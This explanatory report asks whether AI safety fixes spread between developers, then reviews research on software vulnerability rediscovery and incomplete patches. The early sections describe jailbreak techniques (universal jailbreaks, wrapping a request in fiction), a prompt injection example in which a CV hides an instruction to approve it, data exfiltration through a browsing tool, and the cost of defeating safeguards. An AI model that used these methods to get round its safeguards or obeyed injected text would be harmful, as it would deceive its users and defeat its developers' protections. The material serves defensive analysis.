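# Do AI safety fixes transfer between companies, or are the same failures rediscovered?

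## What counts as the same safety failure, and what is a fix?

AI companies keep learning of ways their systems go wrong. For example, a user talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, or an assistant follows instructions hidden in a web page. The company then usually changes something to stop the failure. Other companies build their models by similar methods, so their models may have the same weakness. The first company's next model may have it too. If each company has to find the problem again, the public stays exposed until the last one does.

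*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compared the safeguards of four leading models, meaning the technical measures that should stop a model from giving dangerous help or taking harmful actions. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a way of prompting each model that defeats its safeguards on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for under $300. Those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, and FAR.AI estimated that defeating either would cost more than $14,000. Someone refused by one of the better-protected models will probably try the others, so the level of protection depends on the weakest safeguards among the available models that are capable enough to help.

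### Models, companies and two kinds of attack

A developer is a company that trains an AI model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Given a quiz question, it may produce more quiz questions instead of an answer. In post-training, the developer trains the model to be an assistant by showing it good answers, rewarding and penalising its own attempts, and teaching it what to refuse.

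A deployer offers a model to users inside a product. It may be the developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, or a different firm, such as a shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's AI. The shop can change the chatbot's instructions and decide which customer records the chatbot may open, but it usually cannot retrain the model.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a developer might train an AI homework tutor never to give finished answers, but a pupil could get one by putting the question in a story. If the same story worked for nearly every question in the subject, it would be a universal jailbreak.

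Prompt injection works through material that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows the line as if the recruiter had written it. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) has complained that people use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably. In jailbreaking the user is the attacker, whereas in the CV example the user is the victim.

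### Four kinds of fix

The first fix is to retrain the model. In adversarial training, developers construct inputs that make the model fail and then train it to handle them. The resulting change is spread across the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody can locate it afterwards. The only way to judge such a fix is to attack the model again. Willison describes a public contest in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret, and all of them failed. He gives some credit to the training that developers now do against prompt injection, but adds that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

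A developer can also add a safety classifier without changing the model. This is a separate AI system that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company did this after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. On June 12 the US government responded to the finding with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model. By June 30 Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

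Restricting tools and data is a different kind of fix, because it accepts that the model can be fooled and limits the harm that can result. David C recommends this approach for prompt injection and passes on a rule: when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading emails from strangers would then have no access to anything a stranger should not touch. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so it holds however persuasive the email is.

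The last kind is the ordinary software patch. Some AI model files can carry malicious code that runs when a program loads them. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* points out that this flaw is not in the model and that switching to a safe file format removes it.

These remedies differ in how easily another developer can copy them and in how completely they fix the problem. David C draws a comparison with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. They can't enforce that separation in a language model, because everything it receives is text from which it predicts more text, and David C thinks it quite possible that no complete remedy will ever exist. In a study for the RAND research institute, *A Structured Approach to Identifying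 and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identified 31 classes of weakness in generative AI and judged many of them only partly patchable.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Google has said that such problems need long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The disagreement is partly about what "fix" means. Anthropic blocked one reported technique in less than three weeks, but it also says that making any model fully jailbreak-proof is probably impossible.

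### Four ways a failure comes back

Rediscovery is a second, independent finding of the same flaw. An example comes from Claude's web-browsing tool, which Anthropic had designed to prevent hidden instructions from making it send private data out through web addresses. In July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had found a gap in the design and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by narrowing which links the tool may follow. It paid no reward, saying its own staff had already identified the problem. If so, Paul rediscovered the flaw, but the only evidence available to outsiders is Anthropic's statement.

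A variant is a flaw closely related to one already reported or patched, often with the same root cause. Variants naturally arise when a fix is narrower than the underlying weakness. David C warns that a filter that blocks one known prompt injection phrase leaves room for variants, because an attacker can reword the phrase endlessly. Paul's finding could also count as a variant, because the original rules closed one route by which data could leak, and the gap was another route to the same leak.

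A regression is the return of a fixed flaw in a later version. In ordinary software, it can happen when a programmer restores old code by mistake. In AI, it can happen without such a mistake, because a model from a fresh pretraining run inherits none of the refusals its predecessor learned. The developer has to teach them again and check that the new model learned them. A classifier or a limit on tools is separate from the model, so it can stay in place as long as someone connects it to the new one.

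Finally, the same flaw may exist in another company's product without anyone having rediscovered it. If someone reads about a jailbreak online and it works on a second chatbot, the second company has the problem too, but no one has found it independently. Shared flaws and independent rediscoveries are hard to tell apart in practice because so much information about attacks is public. FAR.AI, for example, took some of the building blocks for its attacks from public forums and code repositories.

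### When are two failures the same?

Identifying any of the four kinds of recurrence depends on being able to tell whether two failures are the same. In software security, the CVE Program gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities identification numbers, known as CVEs, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The main test in the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) is whether flaws are "independently fixable", meaning that one could be fixed without fixing the other. Products that share the vulnerable code share one number, while products with the same mistake in separately written code should each get their own. Engineers can apply this test because they can inspect both products.

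Even so, it leaves much to judgement. When a fix is incomplete, the organisation that assigns the numbers may treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the old number, so the same events can be recorded as one flaw or two. Jacobs (2026), in *The Vulnerability Identity Crisis*, reports finding 29 definitions of "vulnerability" and proposes, with Art Manion, to identify each vulnerability by the system affected, the fault in it, the conditions an attacker needs, and the resulting security failure.

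With a jailbreak, we can identify the system, the conditions (the prompt) and the failure (the forbidden answer), but not the fault that caused it. That fault lies somewhere in the model's weights, and Alhajjar and colleagues stress that it arose through statistical learning, not a programmer's mistake. With no piece of code to compare, people use other criteria to decide whether two failures are the same. They may define the failure as the exact prompt, the technique behind it (such as wrapping a request in fiction), or a general weakness (such as the inability to tell instructions from data).

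The CVE rules give different answers depending on which of these one picks. When a product is vulnerable because it relies on another product's functions, the rules require a single CVE number if there is no secure way to use those functions, and a separate number for each vulnerable product if there is. Under this rule, one number might cover prompt injection in every chatbot in the world if the weakness lies in language models as such. But if deployers can secure their products by limiting the model's tools, each product that lacks such limits would need its own number. NVIDIA argues that models should rarely get CVE numbers, because most of their weaknesses belong to machine learning as a class and a number would not help anyone find a remedy. NVIDIA releases models itself and so is not neutral, but minutes of the CVE Board record a similar view from the programme's AI working group, that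 most issues arise in the applications of models and not in the models.

An invented example shows how much the count of repeated failures depends on the definition of "same failure." Two developers, Alder and Birch, sell rival chatbots. Last year Alder dealt with a batch of reported jailbreaks. This year outsiders report 20 prompts that break Birch's chatbot, and an analyst asks how many of Birch's failures Alder had already encountered.

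| What counts as one failure | Failures at Birch | Already met at Alder | Recurrence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| The technique | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| The general weakness | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The events are the same in every row. Counting reports instead of techniques would give a rate of 90% if the six familiar techniques accounted for 18 of the 20 prompts. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 5% is the share of attacks that Birch would have stopped with a copy of Alder's list of blocked prompts. The 75% is relevant to whether a classifier trained on Alder's examples might have helped. The 100% is not very informative, because almost any jailbreak will fit under a sufficiently general heading.

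The number of failures in FAR.AI's test also depends on whether we count prompts or classes of attack. Its automated toolkit produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weaker models, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that every weakness belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, found that indexing every near-identical case took too much of their time. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced "variants" as a way to record such cases without a full entry for each.

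### Attack transfer and fix transfer

An attack transfers when a jailbreak or prompt injection that works on one model also works on another. Researchers can measure this from outside by trying the same prompts on several models. A fix transfers when one company's remedy, or the knowledge behind it, leads another company to fix the same vulnerability. This happens inside companies, and most of the public evidence for it is indirect.

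In April 2025, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, described two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. One of them also worked on Meta's. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) therefore documents attack transfer across most of the industry, but it has only one sentence on remedies, which is that various vendors had altered their services. In its company-by-company list, six of the seven entries are marked "unknown" and have no statement from the vendor. The seventh, DeepSeek, is marked "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although CERT/CC's own description names it among the affected. DeepSeek considered the report a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural flaw.

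An attack's failure on a second model doesn't prove that a fix has spread, either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same data with the same safety training, varying only the random seed of the pretraining run. The attack template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs, with no fix to explain the difference. A second company's model may likewise resist a known jailbreak by chance, and the company's next model may be vulnerable to it.

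Simultaneous repairs also don't show that one company copied another. In August 2026 Willison described research on a weakness in how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google returned their models' hidden reasoning to customers in encrypted form. The researchers reported it to all three companies, and afterwards their attacks no longer worked on any of them. Since each company was told directly, each may have devised its own repair.

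Direct evidence that a fix transferred would show what one company changed and when, when another company learned of it, and what the second company then did. For software, CVE records and published patches record this kind of information. AI services mostly run on the developer's own computers, where a change reaches every user without notice. OpenAI's policy is to assign CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but generally not to flaws on its servers, so a fix to ChatGPT itself will usually have no public number that another developer could look up.

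## How often do different people find the same software flaw?

For more than twenty years, security researchers have tried to measure how often people independently find the same software flaw. The rate matters to anyone who keeps a flaw secret, such as a spy agency that uses it or a company still working on a patch, because the secret lasts only until somebody else finds it. Similarly, an AI company that fixes a weakness without telling its competitors does little harm if nobody is likely to find the same weakness in a competitor's model.

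The software studies measure how often people searching the same product find the same flaw, so their rates don't apply directly to models that two companies trained separately. They do show what affects the rediscovery rate and how it changes when AI systems also look for flaws.

### Is it worth looking for flaws at all?

Much of the research responds to Rescorla's argument in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). When a software maker publishes a flaw and its patch, attackers learn about the flaw too. Many users take months to install the patch, and attackers break into some of their computers in the meantime. If nobody else would ever have found the flaw, publication caused those break-ins. Secrecy does harm only if an attacker finds the flaw independently. The attacker can then exploit it privately until someone notices. The maker then publishes a patch, and the public attacks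 follow anyway.

Let P be the cost of the public attacks, S the cost of the secret ones, and p the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Rescorla showed that disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

p × (S + P) > P

If p is 8%, the secret attacks would have to cost more than 11 times as much as the public ones to justify disclosure. If p is 50%, they would only have to cost more than the public ones.

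Rescorla thought p, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw, was small. He fitted statistical models to records of flaws found between 1997 and 2002 and saw little sign that any program was running out of them. Even on an optimistic fit, half of the flaws would remain after two and a half years. Two people searching at random among so many flaws will rarely find the same one.

The weak point in Rescorla's argument is his assumption that people find flaws at random, with every remaining flaw equally likely to be found next. He reasoned that different researchers examine different parts of a program, but he acknowledged that the assumption mattered. If people always found flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find a flaw that one person had kept secret.

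Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) counted the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that the company credited more than one party with finding. There were 14, or 7.69% of the total. That count is small, and it depends on how Microsoft gave credit. Flashpoint, a security intelligence company that publishes a similar dataset, points out that Microsoft doesn't always credit everyone who finds a flaw, which hides some repeats. In one later case, Microsoft credited the same researcher twice for one flaw, through two reward programmes, which created a false repeat. Ozment called his evidence rough and concluded only that rediscovery was too common to ignore.

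### Larger counts give different answers

In March 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of 207 exploits from a private collection. An exploit is a working method of attack, and these used flaws that the software makers hadn't known about. According to the passages Flashpoint quotes, outsiders had found a median of 5.76% of the flaws after a year. RAND concluded that disclosing a flaw may give only modest protection and that stockpiling flaws may be reasonable.

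In *Taking Stock*, published the same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reached a very different conclusion from public records. The first version, in July, covered more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that 15% to 20% were found at least twice within a year. After criticism, they rechecked the Chrome and Firefox records. They had counted reports labeled as duplicates in Chrome's bug database, but many of those came from Google's automated testing system, and others were repeat reports from the same person. The October revision counts a repeat only when two different parties reported the flaw, though one of them can still be Google, including its automated tests.

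These corrections lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The revised dataset has just over 2,600 flaws, and Herr and colleagues give an overall rediscovery rate of 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeats came within a month of the first report.

A larger 2023 study by Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, analysed over 25,000 valid security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and about 6,000 for Firefox. Both projects pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In the stable releases that ordinary people use, 8.63% of Chromium's flaws and 9.27% of Firefox's had more than one finder. In the development releases, which mainly testers use, the figures were 4.26% and 12.37%.

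| Study | Flaws examined | Who counts as the second finder | Share with a second finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft products, 2002–2004 | Another party that Microsoft credited | 7.7% |
| RAND | 207 exploits in a private collection, 2002–2016 | An outsider whose find became known | 0.9% in 90 days, 5.8% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Over 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL | Another party that reported the flaw | 12.7% |
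| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium and Firefox, up to 2022 | Another person who reported the flaw | 4.3% to 12.4% |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different lengths of time. RAND's figures range from under 1% to 40%, depending on the interval. In the Android data, which Herr and colleagues didn't have to correct, the rediscovery rate rose from 13.9% within 60 days to over 21% within 120 days.

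A second finder also has less time if the maker fixes the flaw quickly. People rarely report a flaw after it is patched, so a company that patches quickly will record few repeats even if its flaws are easy to find. Chromium took an average of 12 days to fix flaws in development releases and 81 days in stable ones. Far more people were also looking at the stable releases, where 1,297 outsiders reported flaws, compared with 198 for the development releases. Atefi and colleagues therefore argue that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, even though they are rediscovered at a higher rate.

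Counting reports instead of flaws gives a higher figure. Chromium had 3,905 duplicate reports and 21,453 original ones, a ratio of 18%. That is at least twice the share of flaws with a second finder in either type of release. One likely reason is that a single flaw can have several duplicate reports. Flashpoint found an extreme case in Microsoft's records, in which nine researchers had discovered the same flaw.

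RAND's data differ from the rest because they come from a private collection of exploits. Secretive groups don't announce the exploits they hold, so RAND could count only the overlap between one group's collection and what others disclosed publicly. RAND also suggested that people who collect exploits look for different flaws and use different methods than people who report flaws. Flashpoint objects that nobody else can check any of this because the dataset is closed.

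A flaw's severity may also affect how often it is rediscovered, but the evidence conflicts. In data from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, a second person found 16.9% of the most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two categories. In Chromium and Firefox, the most severe flaws were rediscovered more often than the others, and Atefi and colleagues think this is partly because higher rewards for them attract more people.

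### Why a known flaw is more likely to turn up again

Rescorla's assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find makes rediscovery look rarer than it is. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones. On average, people find each easy flaw once a year and each hard flaw 0.02 times a year, or once every 50 years. If the finds come at random times, a flaw found r times a year on average has a 1 − e^(−r) chance of being found at least once in a given year.

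Suppose the people who find flaws in the first year keep them secret, so nobody patches them, and others go on searching at the same rates.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the program | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Chance that someone finds a given flaw within a year | 63% | 2% | 8% |
| Number found in the first year | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| Number of those found again in the second year | 40 | fewer than 1 | 40 |

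The average flaw has an 8% chance of being found within a year. But once someone has found a flaw, the chance that another person finds it in the following year is 40 out of 81, or about 50%. The chance is higher because people mostly find the easy flaws, which others are also more likely to find. Using 8% instead of 50% in Rescorla's inequality could reverse the decision.

A company that finds a weakness in its own AI model should therefore be wary of assuming that others are no more likely to find it than to find a typical weakness. If the company found it without much effort, others probably can too.

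The same example shows why few flaws in an old collection of secrets may be found again. Each year other people find most of the easy flaws in it, so those that remain secret are increasingly the hard ones. A flaw that has gone four years without a second finder has only about a 6% chance of getting one in the fifth year. The example's numbers are invented, so the match with RAND's figure is a coincidence. But RAND's exploits stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, so a similar effect may have lowered its rate.

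As the example predicts, Atefi and colleagues found in the browser data that the chance of a repeat fell steeply in the first few days after a report, then levelled off into a long tail. They inferred that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. They also considered whether people tend to find flaws soon after programmers introduce them. That can't explain every cluster of discoveries. Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, had gone unnoticed for about two years when a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other.

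### Duplicate reports since AI joined the search

All of these studies used data from before 2023. Since then, AI systems have become good at finding flaws, and maintainers of open-source software have begun to complain about duplicate reports. In a comment that Willison republished in April 2026, the developer Willy Tarreau said the Linux kernel's security mailing list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. He said that most were correct, and that duplicates now came in daily, which had never happened before.

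Other maintainers described the same thing in an email discussion that spring. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026) of Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, wrote that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, the period when maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a patch. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer, was seeing duplicate reports within the few days it takes to get a fix accepted.

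In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. No one else in the discussion offered a rate. The estimate is well above the highest rate Herr and colleagues found for any product, 21.9% for Android, but it is one developer's impression of one project.

ROI AI, a company that uses AI to look for flaws, disagreed in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. If each report had a one-in-three chance of being a duplicate, the chance of a dozen in a row without one would be under 1%. However, the project may have been slow to check the reports, or ROI AI may have reported each flaw first, so that any duplicates were other people's reports.

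Outsiders can't easily settle such disagreements because they can't see what a project has received privately. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find flaws in mobile apps, led to 12 new findings that the apps' maintainers confirmed as real. The paper doesn't claim to have found any of them first, since someone else might have reported them privately. Contest organisers can sometimes check whether a flaw was already known. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2026, two teams broke into Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, but the organisers already had both flaws in their database, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026).

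More searching would produce more duplicates even if everyone used different methods. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl, the data-transfer tool he leads, was getting four to five times as many security reports as in 2024, and that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds received in recent months. HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other companies, reported that submissions had grown by 76% in a year. If people found every flaw in the invented program above at five times the original rate, the chance that a known flaw gets a second finder within a month would rise from about 6% to about 19%.

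If people also use the same AI systems, they may find even more of the same flaws. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, blamed this for the duplicate reports on the kernel's security mailing list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* (May 2026). Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, gave the same explanation for curl's duplicates in October.

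### Do different AI models find the same flaws?

Tests of several models on the same code seem at first to contradict the maintainers. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a study in which the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects. After removing false alarms and repeats, Echo had 121 potential flaws. All three models found one of these, exactly two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100. So more than one model found 17% of the potential flaws, which is within the range of the older human rates.

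The overlap may be small partly because a model doesn't find the same things every time. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on ordinary programming bugs, including ones that don't affect security. When they ran GPT-5.6 Luna repeatedly on the same code, one run found on average only 57% of what another had found. If a model often misses things it found before, comparing single runs of two models will understate how much both can find. Maintainers receive reports from many people running many searches, so they will see more of the overlap.

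Paina and colleagues also tested whether bugs that are easy for one model to find are easy for others. For bugs that the software's maintainers later fixed, they counted how many of nine Luna runs found each one. Another model had a 5% chance of finding a bug that none of the nine runs had found, and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine had found. If difficulty had depended only on the type of bug, the chance would have stayed between 12% and 17%. This resembles the invented program with its easy and hard flaws, except that here the models agree on which ones are easy.

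The AI systems' findings overlap less with people's. Within the same type of bug, Luna's runs typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the bugs that maintainers had fixed. Paina and colleagues found that the AI systems more often reported local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed cases where a program failed to handle some kind of input. An attacker using AI may therefore be more likely to rediscover a flaw that another AI user has found than one that a person found by hand.

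Another way to test rediscovery is to give models code with a known flaw. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) did this with 95 flaws that their company, AISLE, had originally found with its own AI system. Ten cheap models had four attempts at each flaw, and the best model found 65 of the 95. When the models also had a short briefing about the code, there were 21 flaws that every model found and 11 that none found. Nearly all of the 21 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, whereas nine of the 11 were in large C programs.

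These results probably overstate how often rediscovery happens in practice. AISLE sells flaw-finding software and chose the flaws from its own finds. The models received the files containing the flaws, so they didn't have to search a whole program. The flaws were also public, so some models may have seen them in training. The numbers were lower in a smaller test, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), which used six bugs connected with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. With three attempts at each bug, GPT-5.5 found three of the six and Claude Opus 4.7 found one.

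### Do the older rates still hold?

For open-source projects that many people now scan with AI, the older rates are probably too low, especially over periods of days or weeks. Tarreau, Lang and Kroah-Hartman all describe more duplicate reports arriving sooner. These maintainers give impressions rather than counts like those for Chrome and Firefox, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The older rates are more likely to still hold for flaws that AI systems find difficult, such as the ones in C programs that all ten of AISLE's models missed. None of these figures includes variants that people find after a patch.

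Some maintainers have already changed how they treat reports. New Linux kernel documentation requires people to publicly report bugs they find with AI, and Lang thinks maintainers should treat such flaws as already known. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, taught new members to give private reports special care because the reporter was offering rare knowledge and keeping it from attackers. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that secrecy matters much less now that attackers can ask their own AI system to find flaws. He thinks the hard part is working out which reports are real and fixing those quickly.

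Bagnall still sees a reason to coordinate fixes, even if the flaws are no longer secret. AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a published patch, so it has become more important for the makers of products that share a flaw to release their patches at the same time.

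## How often do patched software flaws return, and how fast do patches spread?

Rediscovery rates concern flaws that nobody has patched yet. Once a patch exists, it may be too narrow, so that attackers find a variant it doesn't block, or it may take months to reach other products that contain the same code. Fixes for AI models can fall short in the same two ways.

### What a complete patch requires

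People who report a flaw usually include a demonstration, such as a web page that makes the browser crash. The quickest repair is to block whatever the demonstration does. Stone, then at Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in widely used software, wrote in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* that vendors often stop there. She calls a patch correct if it leaves no way to exploit the flaw, comprehensive if it covers every place where the flaw occurs, and complete only if it is both.

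In variant analysis, a defender finds the root cause of an attack, meaning the mistake in the code that made it possible, and then looks for the same mistake elsewhere, for example in neighbouring functions, in older versions still in use, or in other products that do the same job. The defender then fixes every instance and adds a regression test, an automatic check that repeats the old attack on each new version. Stone (2022) also advises companies to show a planned patch to the person who reported the flaw, who may notice gaps in it.

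Developers need regression tests because later changes can undo a good patch. In 2013, for example, developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser. A 2016 change reversed the fix, and by 2022 attackers were exploiting the flaw.

*Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 failed fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Some developers had treated the symptoms of a crash and missed its cause. Others understood the cause but made a new mistake in the patch, or overlooked similar code that needed the same change. One patch corrected several of Linux's file systems but left out another with the same flaw. Most of the failures were discovered within 50 to 200 days, but one spelling error went unnoticed for 1,564 days. Liu and colleagues then wrote a program that looks for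 code resembling what earlier patches had corrected. Using the fixes for 1,615 kernel flaws, they found two more incomplete fixes.

### A mistake in Internet Explorer that kept returning

One of Stone's cases is a flaw in JScript, an old Internet Explorer component that runs code from web pages. JScript automatically frees memory that a program has finished with, but it didn't track certain variables and could free memory still in use. In December 2018 researchers discovered that attackers were exploiting this flaw, and Microsoft issued a patch.

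In September 2019 attackers were exploiting the same mistake in a different group of variables. Microsoft patched that too, but the demonstration attack still worked. A November patch fixed that flaw and another variant. In January 2020 the attackers returned with a version that differed from September's by only a few lines, and in April Microsoft patched another variant. Google attributed the four exploited flaws to a single attacker, who had used the same method each time. Stone points out that a comprehensive first patch would have forced that attacker to look for something new. The CVE list has five entries for what might be counted as one root cause.

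A variant can also appear much faster. On November 14, 2023, Microsoft patched a way around SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns people about suspicious files. The patch was narrow, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *ZDI Threat Hunting 2024*, and by December a criminal group was using a new way around it to attack financial traders. The Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers.

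### How many zero-days are variants?

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Google keeps a list of zero-days that have been detected in attacks, and Stone counted how many were variants of already known flaws in each of three periods. The most recent count is in *The ups and downs of 0-days* (Stone, 2023).

| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants of known flaws | Share |
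|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 2022, to June 15 | 18 | at least 9 | 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

Subtracting the first-half figures for 2022 from the full-year figures leaves 8 variants among 23 zero-days in the second half, or 35%, a lower share than in the first half. More than a fifth of the year's zero-days were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021. In those cases, the makers already knew that attackers were interested in that part of their software.

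Only a looser measure is available for 2021. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, Stone wrote that just two of 58 zero-days stood out as novel. The other 56 weren't all variants, since an attacker can use familiar methods on an unrelated flaw. Google's later reviews mostly cover who is attacking whom. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) counted 97 zero-days in 2023, and *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 in 2025, but neither reports what share were variants.

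The shares are also less certain than they look. In 2024 Google combined its list with one from Mandiant, a security company it owns, and the total for 2022 rose from 41 to 62. If the new list contains all of the old one, the share of variants in 2022 could be between 27% and 61%, depending on how many of the 21 additions were variants.

Classifying a flaw as a variant also takes judgement. One of the six from 2020 was a flaw in Apple's software that resembled one reported to Microsoft six years earlier. Another was in Firefox, and Stone doubted that attackers had exploited it. Leaving out the Firefox case and treating the Apple one as unrelated would reduce the 2020 share to 4 out of 23, or 17%.

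All of these counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed. Apple and Google's Android team began marking exploited flaws in their bulletins only around the start of 2021. Stone estimated that without that change, the public would probably not have heard of at least 12 of that year's zero-days. Defenders who have just studied a flaw may also be better at recognising similar attacks, which would make variants look more common than they are.

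### How often do patches fail?

Google starts from attacks and checks whether each one involved an earlier flaw. Its counts leave out the many patches that worked, so the 2022 figure doesn't mean that 41% of patches fail.

Suppose a company patches 1,000 flaws in a year, and 20 of the patches are incomplete. Attackers exploit variants of eight of the incompletely patched flaws, along with 12 unrelated flaws. Variants then make up 40% of the zero-days, although only 2% of the patches failed. If the company made its software harder to attack in general, and attackers still exploited the same eight variants but only four unrelated flaws, the share of variants would rise to 67% even though the patches were no worse.

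To estimate how often patches fail, researchers have to start from the patches. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 CVEs in open-source software with public patches. Of these, 1,646 had more than one patch listed, usually for a harmless reason such as a separate patch for each version of the program. But in 641 cases the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug, together about 3% of all the CVEs.

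The true rate is probably higher, because this method counts a failure only if someone adds the second patch to the original record, and the correction often gets its own CVE number. The 26 failures that Liu and colleagues studied involved 52 CVEs, and they had to search 17 databases and mailing lists to find them. They cite an earlier estimate that 12% of security fixes are incomplete.

A more direct method is to attack the patched version. In *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) did this for npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. They assembled 1,159 flaws, each with a working test attack, and ran the attacks on the versions that public advisories listed as patched. The attack still worked in 94 cases, or at least 8% of those with a listed patch. Some of these advisories may have named the wrong version, so Afonso and colleagues repeated the 94 attacks on the newest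 version of each package. Two packages were still vulnerable, one with more than 980,000 weekly downloads and the other with more than 500,000.

These estimates range from about 3% to 12%, well below the share of zero-days that are variants. They mostly cover open-source software, where outsiders can inspect a patch, and may not hold for products such as Windows.

Dustin Childs, communications manager of the Zero Day Initiative, told Hurley (2022) that 10% to 20% of the bugs it bought resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. That is a share of newly reported flaws, most of which attackers may never have used. Childs thought patches had got worse because companies preferred to have their engineers work on the next version. In response, the Zero Day Initiative gave companies less time to fix these flaws before it published them. Its usual limit is 120 days, but Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure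 Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, announced limits of 30, 60 or 90 days for flaws left by bad patches, with the shortest for critical flaws that attackers were likely to exploit.

### Repeat flaws have become much more common in npm

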